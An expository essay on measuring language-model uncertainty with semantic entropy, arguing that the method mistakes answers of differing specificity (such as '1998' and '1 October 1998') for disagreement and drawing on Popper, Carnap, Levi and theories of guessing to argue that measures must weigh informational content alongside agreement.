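# Measuring uncertainty when correct answers differ in how specific they are

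## What uncertainty measures count, and the case of the year and the exact date

Uncertainty quantification for language models assigns a model's answer a number that indicates how likely the answer is to be wrong. A common method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Ten identical answers suggest that the model learned something that settles the question, rightly or wrongly, while ten different answers suggest that it is guessing. The result depends on the rule for deciding when two answers differ, and the usual rules work badly when several answers are correct but some are more specific than others. An answer is more specific when it rules out more possibilities. For example, "1 October 1998" is more specific than "1998" because it excludes every other day of that year.

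The best-known example comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that brought the approach to wide attention. The researchers asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they printed, one gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. Their measure, semantic entropy, put the year and the exact date into separate groups, treated the model as uncertain, and wrongly predicted a confabulation, their word for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. Both answers are true. In *Britain's TV revolution starts today today*, a story that The Independent posted late on 30 September for the next day's readers, Robins (1998) reported the launch as that day's news. A cruder measure in the same comparison, which uses only the probabilities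 of the wordings, correctly predicted no confabulation.

One false alarm about a television launch does no harm, but people propose building systems that rely on these scores. A medical review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". A gate that stops a correct answer because one sample was vaguer than the others causes a refusal or a needless human check, and people who see many such false alarms will start to ignore them.

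### Why anyone asks the same question ten times

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution that it recomputes at every step, so its answer to the same question may change. Farquhar and colleagues make use of this variation. They noticed that a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, even when the instructions are identical and only the random seed differs. Repeated sampling exposes this arbitrariness but, as they state, cannot expose an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from its training data.

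Using the probability of a single answer would take less computation, but that probability applies only to the answer's exact wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced semantic entropy, give the example of a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". The probability of either sentence then understates the model's confidence that Paris is the capital. Some commercial services also don't provide token probabilities. Sampling avoids both problems but takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, according to an estimate in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the blog post that OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, wrote to accompany the 2024 paper.

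### Entropy

Once there are several answers, something has to turn their spread into a number, and the standard choice is entropy, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948. Start with surprise. An outcome of probability $p$ carries a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits: none if the outcome was certain, one bit for heads on a fair coin, 3.32 bits for something with one chance in ten. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

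$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. With four possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum of two bits when all four are equally likely.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented model that names the capital of France. If it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 1.36 bits (they print 0.94 because they use natural logarithms). If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy over the wordings is still 1.36 bits. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, and adding their probabilities gives a distribution of 0.9 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.47 bits, which better describes a model that is nearly sure.

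The formula depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are or how they relate to one another. This is harmless as long as the outcomes are mutually exclusive. Kuhn and colleagues observe that this holds in most machine-learning problems; for example, an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. Free text is an exception because many sentences can share one meaning, which is the problem they set out to fix. It is also an exception because two answers can differ in meaning and both be true.

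### How semantic entropy works

The procedure in Farquhar and colleagues' version runs as follows.

1. Sample several answers to the question and record the probability that the model assigned to each. They drew ten, at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's probabilities neither sharpened nor flattened, and cut off the least likely tokens.
2. Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. One answer entails another if, given the question, the second must be true whenever the first is. They gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked it to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", then repeated the test with the answers swapped.
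3. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The algorithm takes the answers one by one, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and opens a new group if it finds no match.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
5. Compute the entropy of the resulting distribution over groups.

In symbols, if $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer $s$ to the question $x$, and $c$ is a group of answers with a shared meaning, then

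$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log_2 P(c \mid x).$$

The entailment test has to include the question, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when it is read as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" Length also has to be corrected for, since longer answers have lower probabilities. The method therefore averages the log-probability over the tokens of each answer before adding up the probabilities in each group, then rescales the group totals so that they sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this length correction has some empirical success but little theory behind it.

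A discrete version ignores the token probabilities and counts samples, so a group that holds four of the ten answers gets a probability of 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues devised it for GPT-4, which did not expose probabilities when they ran their experiments, and found that it performs about as well as the full version. Because it needs only the text of the answers, it works with any model, and *SENECA* (2026) lists it among the established methods for models whose internals are inaccessible. For the three printed BSkyB answers alone, which form groups of one third and two thirds, it gives 0.92 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

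The discrete version also has a known downward bias. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared it with the full version computed from 100 samples, across five models and four datasets. With ten samples, the discrete version was too low on average, because meanings that the model rarely produces tend not to appear. This shortfall won't necessarily cancel the inflation from splitting years and dates, because it depends on how many rare meanings the model could produce, while the inflation depends on how often the model varies its level of detail.

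### The 2024 results and what came after

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school arithmetic. They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one; guessing scores 0.5. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and plain entropy over wordings averaged 0.691. Two other baselines scored about the same as plain entropy. Asking the model for the probability that its own answer is true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687.

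So grouping by meaning raised AUROC by about ten points, a large gain by the standards of the field. The grouping step that failed in the BSkyB case therefore helped on the whole. The models are now several generations old and the numbers are dated, but the design has lasted much better. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still calls semantic entropy the foundational work among methods that group answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, describe nearly the whole family of methods as one template, in which one component compares answers in pairs and another turns the comparisons into a score. They replaced the comparing component with an encoder trained for the task, and their best variant reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Their models and datasets differ from those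 of 2024, so the 0.76 does not show a decline from the earlier 0.790.

The practice of separating a year from a date has also lasted, in places as a deliberate choice. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) studies questions with several legitimate readings and uses GPT-5.4-mini to sort answers into groups, with a prompt that includes the rule "If two answers differ in date, number, or specificity, keep them separate." That may well be sensible for the paper's purpose, which is to list the distinct answers a model can give. But anyone who used the same prompt in an uncertainty measure would repeat the BSkyB error.

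### What the authors made of the date case

Farquhar and colleagues included the failure in their paper's main table of examples and attributed it to "overly sensitive semantic clustering". They wrote that it would be right to separate the exact date from the year in some contexts, but that the distinction was probably irrelevant here. They concluded that grouping answers requires context and judgement, and added that fixed reference answers are a poor match for open-ended conversation. *Position* (2026), which argues that these measures are clustering algorithms, describes the problem more generally. Bad clustering splits one consistent belief into several spurious groups, which inflates the estimated uncertainty.

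They are right that context matters, and they report the opposite failure in their OATML blog post. When asked what encephalitis inflames, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although the difference matters for this question. A rule that always merged the vaguer answer with the more specific one would fix the BSkyB case but would always get this one wrong.

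"Overly sensitive" is a less accurate diagnosis. The answer that BSkyB launched the service in 1998 does not entail that it launched on 1 October, so an algorithm that groups answers only when each entails the other was correct to keep the year and the exact date apart. Models that judge entailment also make mistakes, but this failure would occur even with a perfect judge. It comes from treating answers that differ in meaning as answers that disagree.

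Differences in specificity can also cause grading errors. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that standard grading marked a full date as wrong if the reference gave only the year. They now accept any date within the right year and check the month and day only if the reference contains them. Without this change, a test can make the uncertainty measure look better than it is. If the grader wrongly fails the full date, and the measure wrongly reports high uncertainty because other samples gave just the year, the test counts the measure as correct.

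### Equivalent, nested and conflicting answers

Two answers are equivalent if each entails the other, nested if only one entails the other, and conflicting if they cannot both be true.

| Relation | Answer A | Answer B | A entails B | B entails A | Semantic entropy puts them in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | "1 October 1998" | "October 1st, 1998" | yes | yes | one group |
| Nested | "1 October 1998" | "1998" | yes | no | two groups |
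| Conflicting | "1998" | "1999" | no | no | two groups |

The terms do not cover every pair of answers. "In 1998" and "on a Thursday" are both true of the launch, but neither entails the other. Such pairs are uncommon among short factual answers, where people and models mostly give more or less detail of the same kind.

The last column of the table shows the problem, which is that nested and conflicting answers are treated the same. The information needed to separate them is often already available. An entailment model should output "entailment" from the date to the year and "neutral" from the year to the date. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) gives the general rule that added specificity gives rise to neutrality. Conflicting answers should produce "contradiction" in both directions. The grouping step checks only whether both outputs are "entailment" and discards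 the rest of this information.

Some newer methods assume that nested answers don't occur. Hoche and colleagues train their encoder on the premise that all correct responses to a question, whatever their length or phrasing, are equivalent. That holds for "Paris" and "It's Paris", but not for the year and the exact date in the BSkyB example, which are both correct but not equivalent. An encoder that has learned the premise well might avoid the false alarm, but only by treating the year and the date as the same answer, which wouldn't help someone who needed the date.

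### Ten invented samples

A slightly larger example makes the size of the effect visible. Suppose a model answers the BSkyB question ten times. Four answers are "1 October 1998", one is "October 1998", four are "1998" and one is "1999". These samples are invented, and no model produced them. No two of the four distinct answers entail each other in both directions, so semantic entropy makes four groups. In the discrete version the arithmetic is:

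| Group | Samples | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1 October 1998" | 4 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| "October 1998" | 1 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| "1998" | 4 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| "1999" | 1 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | | 1.72 |

The result is 1.72 bits. The maximum for four groups is two bits, so the model appears to be close to picking among four answers at random. Yet nine of the ten samples give 1998 as the year, and only the sample "1999" conflicts with the others. Of the 45 pairs that ten samples make, 12 are equivalent, nine are conflicting (all involving "1999"), and the other 24, more than half, are nested. Semantic entropy treats the nested pairs the same way as the conflicting ones.

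The score would be the same if the ten answers were four of "1998", four of "1997", one of "1996" and one of "1999". The groups would again be 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy would be 1.72 bits, even though this model cannot reliably give the year. Removing "1999" from the original ten leaves nine samples that do not conflict, but their semantic entropy is still 1.39 bits.

The 1.72 bits can be split exactly into two parts. Uncertainty about the year, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, accounts for 0.47 bits, the same as for the model that was nearly sure of Paris. The other 1.25 bits come from variation in how much detail the answers within 1998 contain. Reporting only the 0.47 bits would be reasonable for a user who asked about the year, but not for one who needs the exact day, because only four of the ten samples give one. The other six may omit the day because the model could not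 give it correctly or because it gave less detail than it could have, and the samples alone do not show which. Anyone who builds a measure has to decide what number it should return for these ten answers, and whether that number should depend on what the user wanted to know.

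## Why a measure must weigh content as well as agreement

If a measure counted only agreement among samples, a model could get the best possible score on the BSkyB question by answering "at some point in the twentieth century" ten times. These answers are all true, and their semantic entropy is zero because they agree, but they are too vague to help someone who wants to know when the service started.

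Scoring answers by agreement alone favours vague ones, with or without entropy. If answer A entails answer B, then B is at least as probable as A, so making an answer vaguer can never make it less likely to be true. Nor can it lower the answer's support, which is the share of samples that entail it. Of the ten invented samples, four entail "1 October 1998", five entail "October 1998", nine entail "1998" and all ten entail "in the 1990s". A system that picked the answer with the most support would choose "in the 1990s" from these four, and "at some time" would score just as high.

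Philosophers and psychologists who study guessing also argue that probability alone can't make a guess good. *Guessing as Compression* points out that if people simply chose the most probable answer, they would make "maximally vacuous guesses". On seeing a small bird, they would rather say "a sparrow or an ostrich" than "a sparrow". In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) give the example of Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Past applicants with the same choice went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" is a natural guess about where Latif will go, while "Not Yale" is a strange one, although more probable (62%). "Yale or Harvard" is also natural, while "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is strange, although slightly more probable (70% against 68%).

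### Popper's case for improbability and Carnap's reply

Karl Popper built a theory of scientific progress on this point. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) compares the forecasts "it will rain on Friday" and "it will be fine on Saturday" with the forecast that joins them. The joint forecast says more than either part because it rules out everything that either part rules out. It is also no more probable than either part, and normally less. Since probability tends to fall as content rises, a science that looks for theories with more content is also looking for less probable ones. Popper valued these theories for their testability rather than their improbability. Theories that forbid more are easier to refute, so surviving a serious test counts more in their favor.

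Popper's main target was Rudolf Carnap, who spent much of his later career on a logic of probability. In a 1962 preface to the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Carnap replied that people used "degree of confirmation" for two different quantities. One is how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. The other is how much the evidence has raised that probability, and Carnap thought Popper had mostly been talking about this increase. The two can differ greatly. For example, suppose the launch is at first equally likely to have taken place on any day in a ten-year period. Learning that it took place in October 1998 makes "1 October 1998" about 118 times as probable, but its probability is still only 1 in 31.

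In measuring uncertainty, the two positions are easier to combine than the tone of the debate suggests. A user who has to act on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be true, however much the answer says. But Popper's argument still means that this likelihood cannot also measure how good the answer is. Agreement among samples gives only a rough estimate of firmness, since a model can repeat the same mistake, and it does not measure how much the answer says.

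### Two measures of content

Carnap had already helped to supply the missing quantity. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, set out to measure what a statement says, as distinct from how often someone transmits it. They worked with small artificial languages in which one can list every complete description of the world, assigned each description a share of the total probability before any evidence, and defined two measures. If $p$ is the combined share of the descriptions in which a statement is true, its content is either

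$$\text{cont} = 1 - p \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{inf} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}.$$

The measure $1-p$ is the share of possibilities that the statement excludes. The logarithmic measure, in bits, is the number of times the statement halves the possibilities.

The choice between the two measures matters even though both rank nested answers in the same order. Suppose, for example, that BSkyB could have launched on any day from 1990 through 1999, with every day equally likely and leap days ignored.

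| Answer | Days left open | Share of days excluded | Content in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the 1990s" | 3,650 | 0% | 0 |
| "1998" | 365 | 90% | 3.32 |
| "October 1998" | 31 | 99.15% | 6.88 |
| "1 October 1998" | 1 | 99.97% | 11.83 |

Measured by the share of days excluded, the year has 90% of the content of the exact date, and going from the month to the day adds less than one percentage point. Measured in bits, the year has only 28% of the content of the exact date, and going from the month to the day adds 4.95 bits, more than going from the decade to the year.

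The shares of days ruled out by two statements can be added when the statements rule out different days, while their bits can be added when the statements are independent. "Not in 1997" and "not in 1999" each rule out a different 10% of the days, and together they rule out 20%. In bits, they carry 0.15 each but 0.32 together. "In 1998" and "on the first of October" are independent, so their bits, 3.32 and 8.51, add exactly to 11.83. Their shares, 90% and 99.7%, cannot be added because the total would exceed 100%.

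The better measure depends on what the answer is for. Share excluded is right for a clerk who has to find the launch announcement by reading old newspapers one edition at a time, because every day an answer rules out saves the same amount of reading. The year saves the clerk 3,285 editions, and the exact date saves only another 364. Share excluded is a poor measure for a researcher who wants to line up the launch with events of the same week, because the step from month to day matters most for that task. Neither formula suits someone filling in a form that requires a full date, because "1998" is no use to that person.

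#### Content is not surprise

Semantic entropy does not take account of content, even though the logarithmic measure of content has the same form as surprise, the quantity that entropy averages. The two formulas use different probabilities, because surprise depends on how often the model gives an answer, whereas content depends only on how many possibilities the answer leaves open. Among the ten invented samples, "October 1998" has a surprise of 3.32 bits and "1 October 1998" only 1.32, although the exact date leaves fewer possibilities open.

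If the model's own confidence were used for both purposes, a model that was certain of the exact date would give it a probability of one, and the date would absurdly have zero content. Skipper makes a similar point in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* with a five-horse race in which Ajax has a 60% chance of winning and Ember 2%. A win for Ember would be more surprising, but the guesses "Ajax" and "Ember" are equally specific because each names one horse out of five.

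The philosopher Isaac Levi had insisted on this separation since the 1960s. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, notes that Popper, Carnap and Bar-Hillel used one kind of probability for both purposes, whereas his own theory has a separate function for the value of information. An inquirer who cared only about probability would do best by saying nothing. Levi also notes that one who cared only about content would do best by contradicting himself, because a contradiction excludes every possibility, even though it cannot be true.

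### Levi's rule: reject what is improbable for its size

Levi's 1967 book *Gambling with Truth* treats the choice of an answer as a decision under risk. The inquirer starts with a question and a list of complete answers, exactly one of which is true. Philosophers call the list a partition and each answer a cell. The inquirer may accept one cell, accept several joined by "or", or leave all of them open.

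Levi gives an answer credit for being true and credit for its content, and takes a weighted average of the two. His one restriction on the weights is that no false answer may come out ahead of a true one. After some rearranging, the expected value of accepting an answer $A$ becomes

$$E(A) = P(A) - q\,M(A),$$

where $P(A)$ is the inquirer's probability that $A$ is true, $M(A)$ is the share of possibilities that $A$ leaves open, and $q$, the "degree of boldness", lies between 0 and 1. Each cell in the answer contributes its own $P - qM$ to the total. The best answer therefore keeps every cell for which this amount is positive and drops every cell for which it is negative. If the partition has $n$ cells of equal size, $M$ is $1/n$ for each of them, and the rule takes its best-known form: reject a cell if its probability is below $q/n$. Where a cell lands exactly on the threshold, Levi keeps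 it.

*Potential Answers* (Olsson, 2006) gives an example in which a liquid will turn red, white or blue after a reaction, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. When $q$, the inquirer's willingness to risk an error, is 0.3, the threshold is 0.1, so the rule rejects white and blue and the answer is "red". When $q$ is 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.067, so the rule rejects only blue and the answer becomes "red or white", even though the evidence is the same.

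The rule uses the share-excluded measure of content. Levi acknowledges that this assumes rejecting a given cell adds the same value no matter which other cells the inquirer has rejected. The assumption holds for the clerk with the newspapers, but someone for whom it doesn't hold would need a different formula.

#### Dependence on the question

The threshold $q/n$ also depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities. If we treat support as a rough probability and ask in which of ten years BSkyB launched the service, "1999" has a support of 0.1 and the threshold is at most 0.1. Even the boldest inquirer therefore keeps "1999" and answers "1998 or 1999". If we ask only whether the launch was in 1998 or not, there are two cells and the threshold is $q/2$. Any inquirer with a $q$ above 0.2 then rejects "not 1998", which has a support of 0.1, and answers "1998".

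Levi regarded this as the solution to a well-known paradox about lotteries. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts every statement whose probability is above some high threshold will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, while also knowing that one of them will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery. Under Levi's rule, an inquirer who asks which ticket will win rejects none of them, since no ticket's probability of winning is below $q/n$. An inquirer who asks only whether ticket 1 will win may well conclude that it won't. *Levi and the Lottery* (Olsson, 2006) defends this result and the further condition it needs, that nobody may combine answers to different questions and accept them all at once. Olsson argues that little is lost, because people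 only ever accept things in response to some question.

Olsson is less happy with Levi's claim that every group of cells is a possible answer. Someone who wants to know what the liquid will look like won't be satisfied to hear that it will be red or white. Olsson thinks "red or white" answers a more modest question, namely what is the strongest conclusion the evidence allows. Levi's defence is that doubt comes in degrees, and that anyone who rules out partial answers has to show why a definite one is better. Both seem to have a point. "1998" is a reasonable reply to "On what day did BSkyB launch its digital service?", but the person asking would still need to find out the day. Two models that answer "1998" and "1 October 1998" may be equally reliable, even though only the second answers the question in full.

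### Dorst and Mandelkern's rule

Dorst and Mandelkern take Levi as their closest predecessor but are interested in guesses, which commit a person to much less than full acceptance. In their account, a false guess is worth nothing. The value of a true guess depends only on the share of complete answers that it excludes, and that share enters as an exponent:

$$E(A) = P(A) \times J^{\,s(A)}, \qquad s(A) = \frac{\text{complete answers that } A \text{ excludes}}{\text{all complete answers}}.$$

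The number $J$, named after William James, is at least 1 and expresses how much the guesser cares about being informative. At $J = 1$, only probability counts, so the empty answer is best. As $J$ grows, the best guess becomes more specific. In the law-school case, it is "one of the four" up to a $J$ of 1.67, then "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" up to 2.80, then "Yale or Harvard" up to 10.25, and "Yale" beyond that. "Yale or Stanford" is never best, because "Yale or Harvard" excludes just as much and is more probable. "Not Yale" is worse than "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" for the same reason. The formula thus reproduces the judgements that probability alone could not.

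There are two complaints about Levi's rule. The first is that it does not allow someone to guess that a fair coin will land heads, since it keeps both sides whenever they tie. The second is that it ranks the losing answers badly. Asked whether Latif will go to Yale, a guesser with a high $q$ gives "yes" an expected value of $0.38 - q/2$, which is negative once $q$ exceeds 0.76. A contradiction always scores zero, so "he will and he won't" then ranks above "he will". The first complaint has less force against Levi because he was asking what to treat as settled, and nobody should treat a coin toss as settled. The second is more serious for anyone who wants to score answers, because an uncertainty measure has to give a sensible number to every answer a model produces, including the bad ones.

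Best guesses to related questions can also conflict. Suppose a model gives 1 October a probability of 0.4 as the launch date, more than any other day. Its best guess at the date is then 1 October, but if someone asks whether the launch was on 1 October, its best guess is "no", with a probability of 0.6. *Good Guesses* accepts this as a normal effect of changing the question. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that there is a real conflict between the plausible demands that guesses follow the probabilities and that they cohere with one another. It also argues that appealing to a change of context alone does not remove this conflict.

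#### Skipper's objections

Skipper accepts the trade-off but rejects the measure of specificity. In his first example, "heads" and "heads or tails" have the same expected value for a fair coin when $J = 4$, which suggests that the guesser is neutral about risk. For a fair die, however, the formula with the same $J$ gives the highest expected value to guesses that name exactly four of the six numbers. Skipper sees no reason for this, and thinks a neutral guesser should be indifferent among all guesses whenever all outcomes are equally likely.

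His next example is a golf tournament in which Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning, Phil Mickelson 1%, and all other players combined 1%. For almost any $J$, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson". But listing the other players separately increases the number of complete answers, so each name in a guess makes up a smaller share of the total. At $J = 5$, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once there are 157 other players, even though the probabilities for Woods and Mickelson have not changed.

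To fix this, Skipper replaces the share excluded with the logarithm of the ratio of all complete answers to those left open. When all complete answers are equally likely, this is Bar-Hillel and Carnap's logarithmic measure, so the change is the old choice between $1-p$ and $\log(1/p)$, now made within a rule for guessing. The resulting rule passes both tests, but it gives up Dorst and Mandelkern's aim that, for any number of complete answers, some value of $J$ should make a guess of that size best.

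Dorst and Mandelkern do not regard the golf result as an error. They discuss a version of the law-school case in which 32 schools, each with about a 1% chance, replace Stanford and NYU. They predict that people will then be more inclined to say "Yale or Harvard", because those two stand out. Skipper considers this reply and finds it odd that a guess about the favourites should change when a hundred amateurs replace one professional. The disagreement rests on intuitions about cases, and readers' intuitions may well differ.

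#### The rules applied to the date

The objection is stronger for dates than for golf, because nobody knows how many cells a question like "When did BSkyB launch its digital service?" has. The table below applies both versions to four nested answers, again over ten years of 365 days and using support in place of probability. Support understates the probability of the exact date, since the vaguer samples do not rule it out. The entries show how many times more valuable a true exact date has to be than a true "in the 1990s" before each answer becomes the best of the four.

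| Answer | Support | Dorst and Mandelkern (share excluded) | Skipper (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1998" | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| "October 1998" | 0.5 | about 615 | never best |
| "1 October 1998" | 0.4 | about 600 billion | 3.1 |

Practically nobody would prefer the exact date under the share-excluded measure, but under the logarithm, anyone who values it a little more than three times as much as an empty truth would. Both columns use the same samples and form of rule, so the difference comes entirely from the measure of content. "October 1998" is never preferred in the last column because it has hardly more support than the exact date and much less content, which seems a sensible reason to skip it.

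The assumed range also matters. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, widening the range of possible launch years from ten to a hundred raises the $J$ at which the exact date overtakes the year from about 3,400 to a number with 36 digits. Under Skipper's formula, it stays at about 1.15. This is a strong practical argument for measuring content in bits for open questions, where any range is partly arbitrary.

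### What people prefer

These rules describe how a reasonable guesser might trade truth against content, and psychologists have studied how people do it. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked participants to rank estimates of uncertain quantities by preference. The estimates differed in "graininess", meaning how coarse or fine they were. People often preferred a narrow interval that missed the truth to a wide one that contained it. With the launch year, this would be like ranking "1995 to 1997" above "1950 to 2010".

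The result is good evidence that people care about content as well as truth. It also conflicts with an assumption shared by Levi and by Dorst and Mandelkern, that a true answer is worth at least as much as any false one. A likely explanation is that a narrow miss is still close to the truth, and closeness has a value of its own. Dorst and Mandelkern mention such intuitions but deliberately set them aside. A measure for numerical answers would have to include them, because being wrong by a year is quite different from being wrong by a century. Still, a preference among estimates does not show which estimate is safer to use, and a system that has to flag wrong answers cannot count a false answer such as "1995 to 1997" as correct because people like it.

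Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied people who produced answers rather than judged them. Respondents chose how coarse to make their answers, so they could always have given a safe one. But they often gave an informative answer that fell short of their own standard for confidence, especially when they knew little. In those cases, no answer was both informative enough and safe enough, so they had to sacrifice one or the other. They could avoid this choice by answering "don't know" when that option was available.

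A precise answer from a person is therefore weak evidence of confidence. When people are asked for a range that they are, say, 90% sure of, they give ranges that are much too narrow, a well-established finding called overprecision. The usual explanation is overconfidence, but in a separate essay Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people may instead be making their ranges narrow enough to be worth hearing. In a 1997 follow-up, Yaniv and Foster likewise argue that standards for judging estimates should consider the exchange between the person who gives an estimate and the person who uses it. These studies don't show whether language models learn the same habit from human text, but they are a reason not to treat an exact date from a model as a sign of high confidence.

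### Two quantities and an exchange rate

*Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) keeps both quantities without deciding how much probability a gain in specificity is worth. It plots each guess by its probability and specificity. A guess is permissible if no other guess is at least as good on both and better on one. The permissible guesses form what economists and engineers call a Pareto front. In the ten invented samples, "1999" is not on the front, because "1998" is just as specific and has nine times the support. "1998", "October 1998" and "1 October 1998" are all on the front, because support rises with each step down in specificity.

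The front depends only on which answers are more specific than which, so it is the same whether one measures content in shares or in bits. It also needs neither Levi's $q$ nor a value for $J$. This part of the debate can be treated as settled. Agreement and content are separate quantities, neither can replace the other, and an answer that is worse than another on both is a bad answer however the two are weighted. However, the front does not select one of its members, so a measure that has to return a single number or pass a single answer to a user must also specify how much agreement to give up for a given gain in content.

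The samples do not determine that rate. Dorst and Mandelkern propose that people tend to choose a $J$ that makes one guess stand out from the others. If Yale and Harvard have a 40% chance each and the other two schools 10% each, "Yale or Harvard" can beat the next-best guess by a third, while "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" can at best tie. That may well describe how people choose a guess when nobody has told them how much detail to give. But they also say that $J$ does not simply follow the practical stakes, which are what matter for a deployed system. The clerk, the researcher and the person with the form could all receive the same ten samples and be right to want different answers.

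An uncertainty measure sets a weight for content relative to agreement, even if its developer never states one. Semantic entropy sets that weight to zero, so ten copies of "at some time", ten of "1998" and ten of "1 October 1998" all get the same score.

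## Working out how two answers are related

Both quantities that a measure has to weigh depend on entailment. For example, counting the support for "1998" requires knowing that "1 October 1998" entails it and "1999" does not. The first practical step is therefore to label each pair of answers as equivalent, nested, conflicting, or merely compatible, like "in 1998" and "on a Thursday".

Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a judgement in both directions, so each question needs 90 judgements. Removing exact duplicates first saves most of this work. The ten invented BSkyB samples contain only four distinct answers, so they need 12 judgements.

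### Classifiers and prompted models

The usual tool is a natural language inference classifier, a fairly small neural network that reads two texts and outputs "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a Microsoft model further trained on such pairs of texts. They attached the question to each answer and ran the classifier on the two answers in both orders. One judgement takes less time than the main model needs to generate one token.

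A pair of answers is labelled equivalent if both outputs are "entailment", nested if one is "entailment" and the other "neutral", conflicting if both are "contradiction", and merely compatible if both are "neutral". If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, so when a pair comes out as "contradiction" one way and "neutral" the other, at least one output is wrong and the pair should go to a better judge. Mistakes can also create a cycle of one-way entailments among several answers, which a developer has to remove before ordering the answers by specificity.

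"Neutral" seems to be the hardest output to get right, and recognising nested answers depends on it. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* describes a simple classifier built on 17 hand-designed features. It is right 96% of the time on a test set containing only entailments and contradictions, but 83% of the time on the version that also contains neutral pairs. The paper also cites evidence that large trained classifiers rely on superficial patterns in their test sets, so a high published score may not carry over to short answers about dates.

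The alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model whether one answer entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues call this the easiest method, though a bit more expensive. This method also makes the measure depend on a product that its vendor may withdraw. McCabe and colleagues had to replace GPT-3.5, the judge in the original experiments, with GPT-4o-mini after OpenAI retired the older model. Anyone who changes the judge needs to check the new one against human labels.

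Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, object that entailment models need many comparisons and give little insight into why two answers were grouped together. They instead group answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. This takes less computation, but the distance between "dog" and "animal" is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which answer is more specific. Distance also cannot show whether two nearby answers conflict.

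### How often automatic judgements are wrong

Several researchers have compared automatic judgements with human ones. The most recent comparison, in *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, November 2026), covers only pairs that a classifier had merged.

| Check | Judge | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | DeBERTa-large | 300 samples from each of two question sets | 93% and 95% correct |
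| McCabe and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-base | 100 answers to each of 131 questions | same verdict as a person on 85% to 89% of pairs |
| McCabe and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | the same answers | same verdict on 80% to 84% of pairs |
| Lamb and colleagues | DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge | ten answers to each of 100 questions | 94% correct |
| Chejarla | DeBERTa-v3-small | 200 of 9,812 merged pairs | 8% clearly wrong |

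The numbers are not directly comparable because the checks used different questions and counted different things. McCabe and colleagues found little difference between the classifier and the prompted model, and chose the classifier because it costs less. Kuhn and colleagues' high accuracy depends on the answers making sense. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words, and accuracy fell to 61%.

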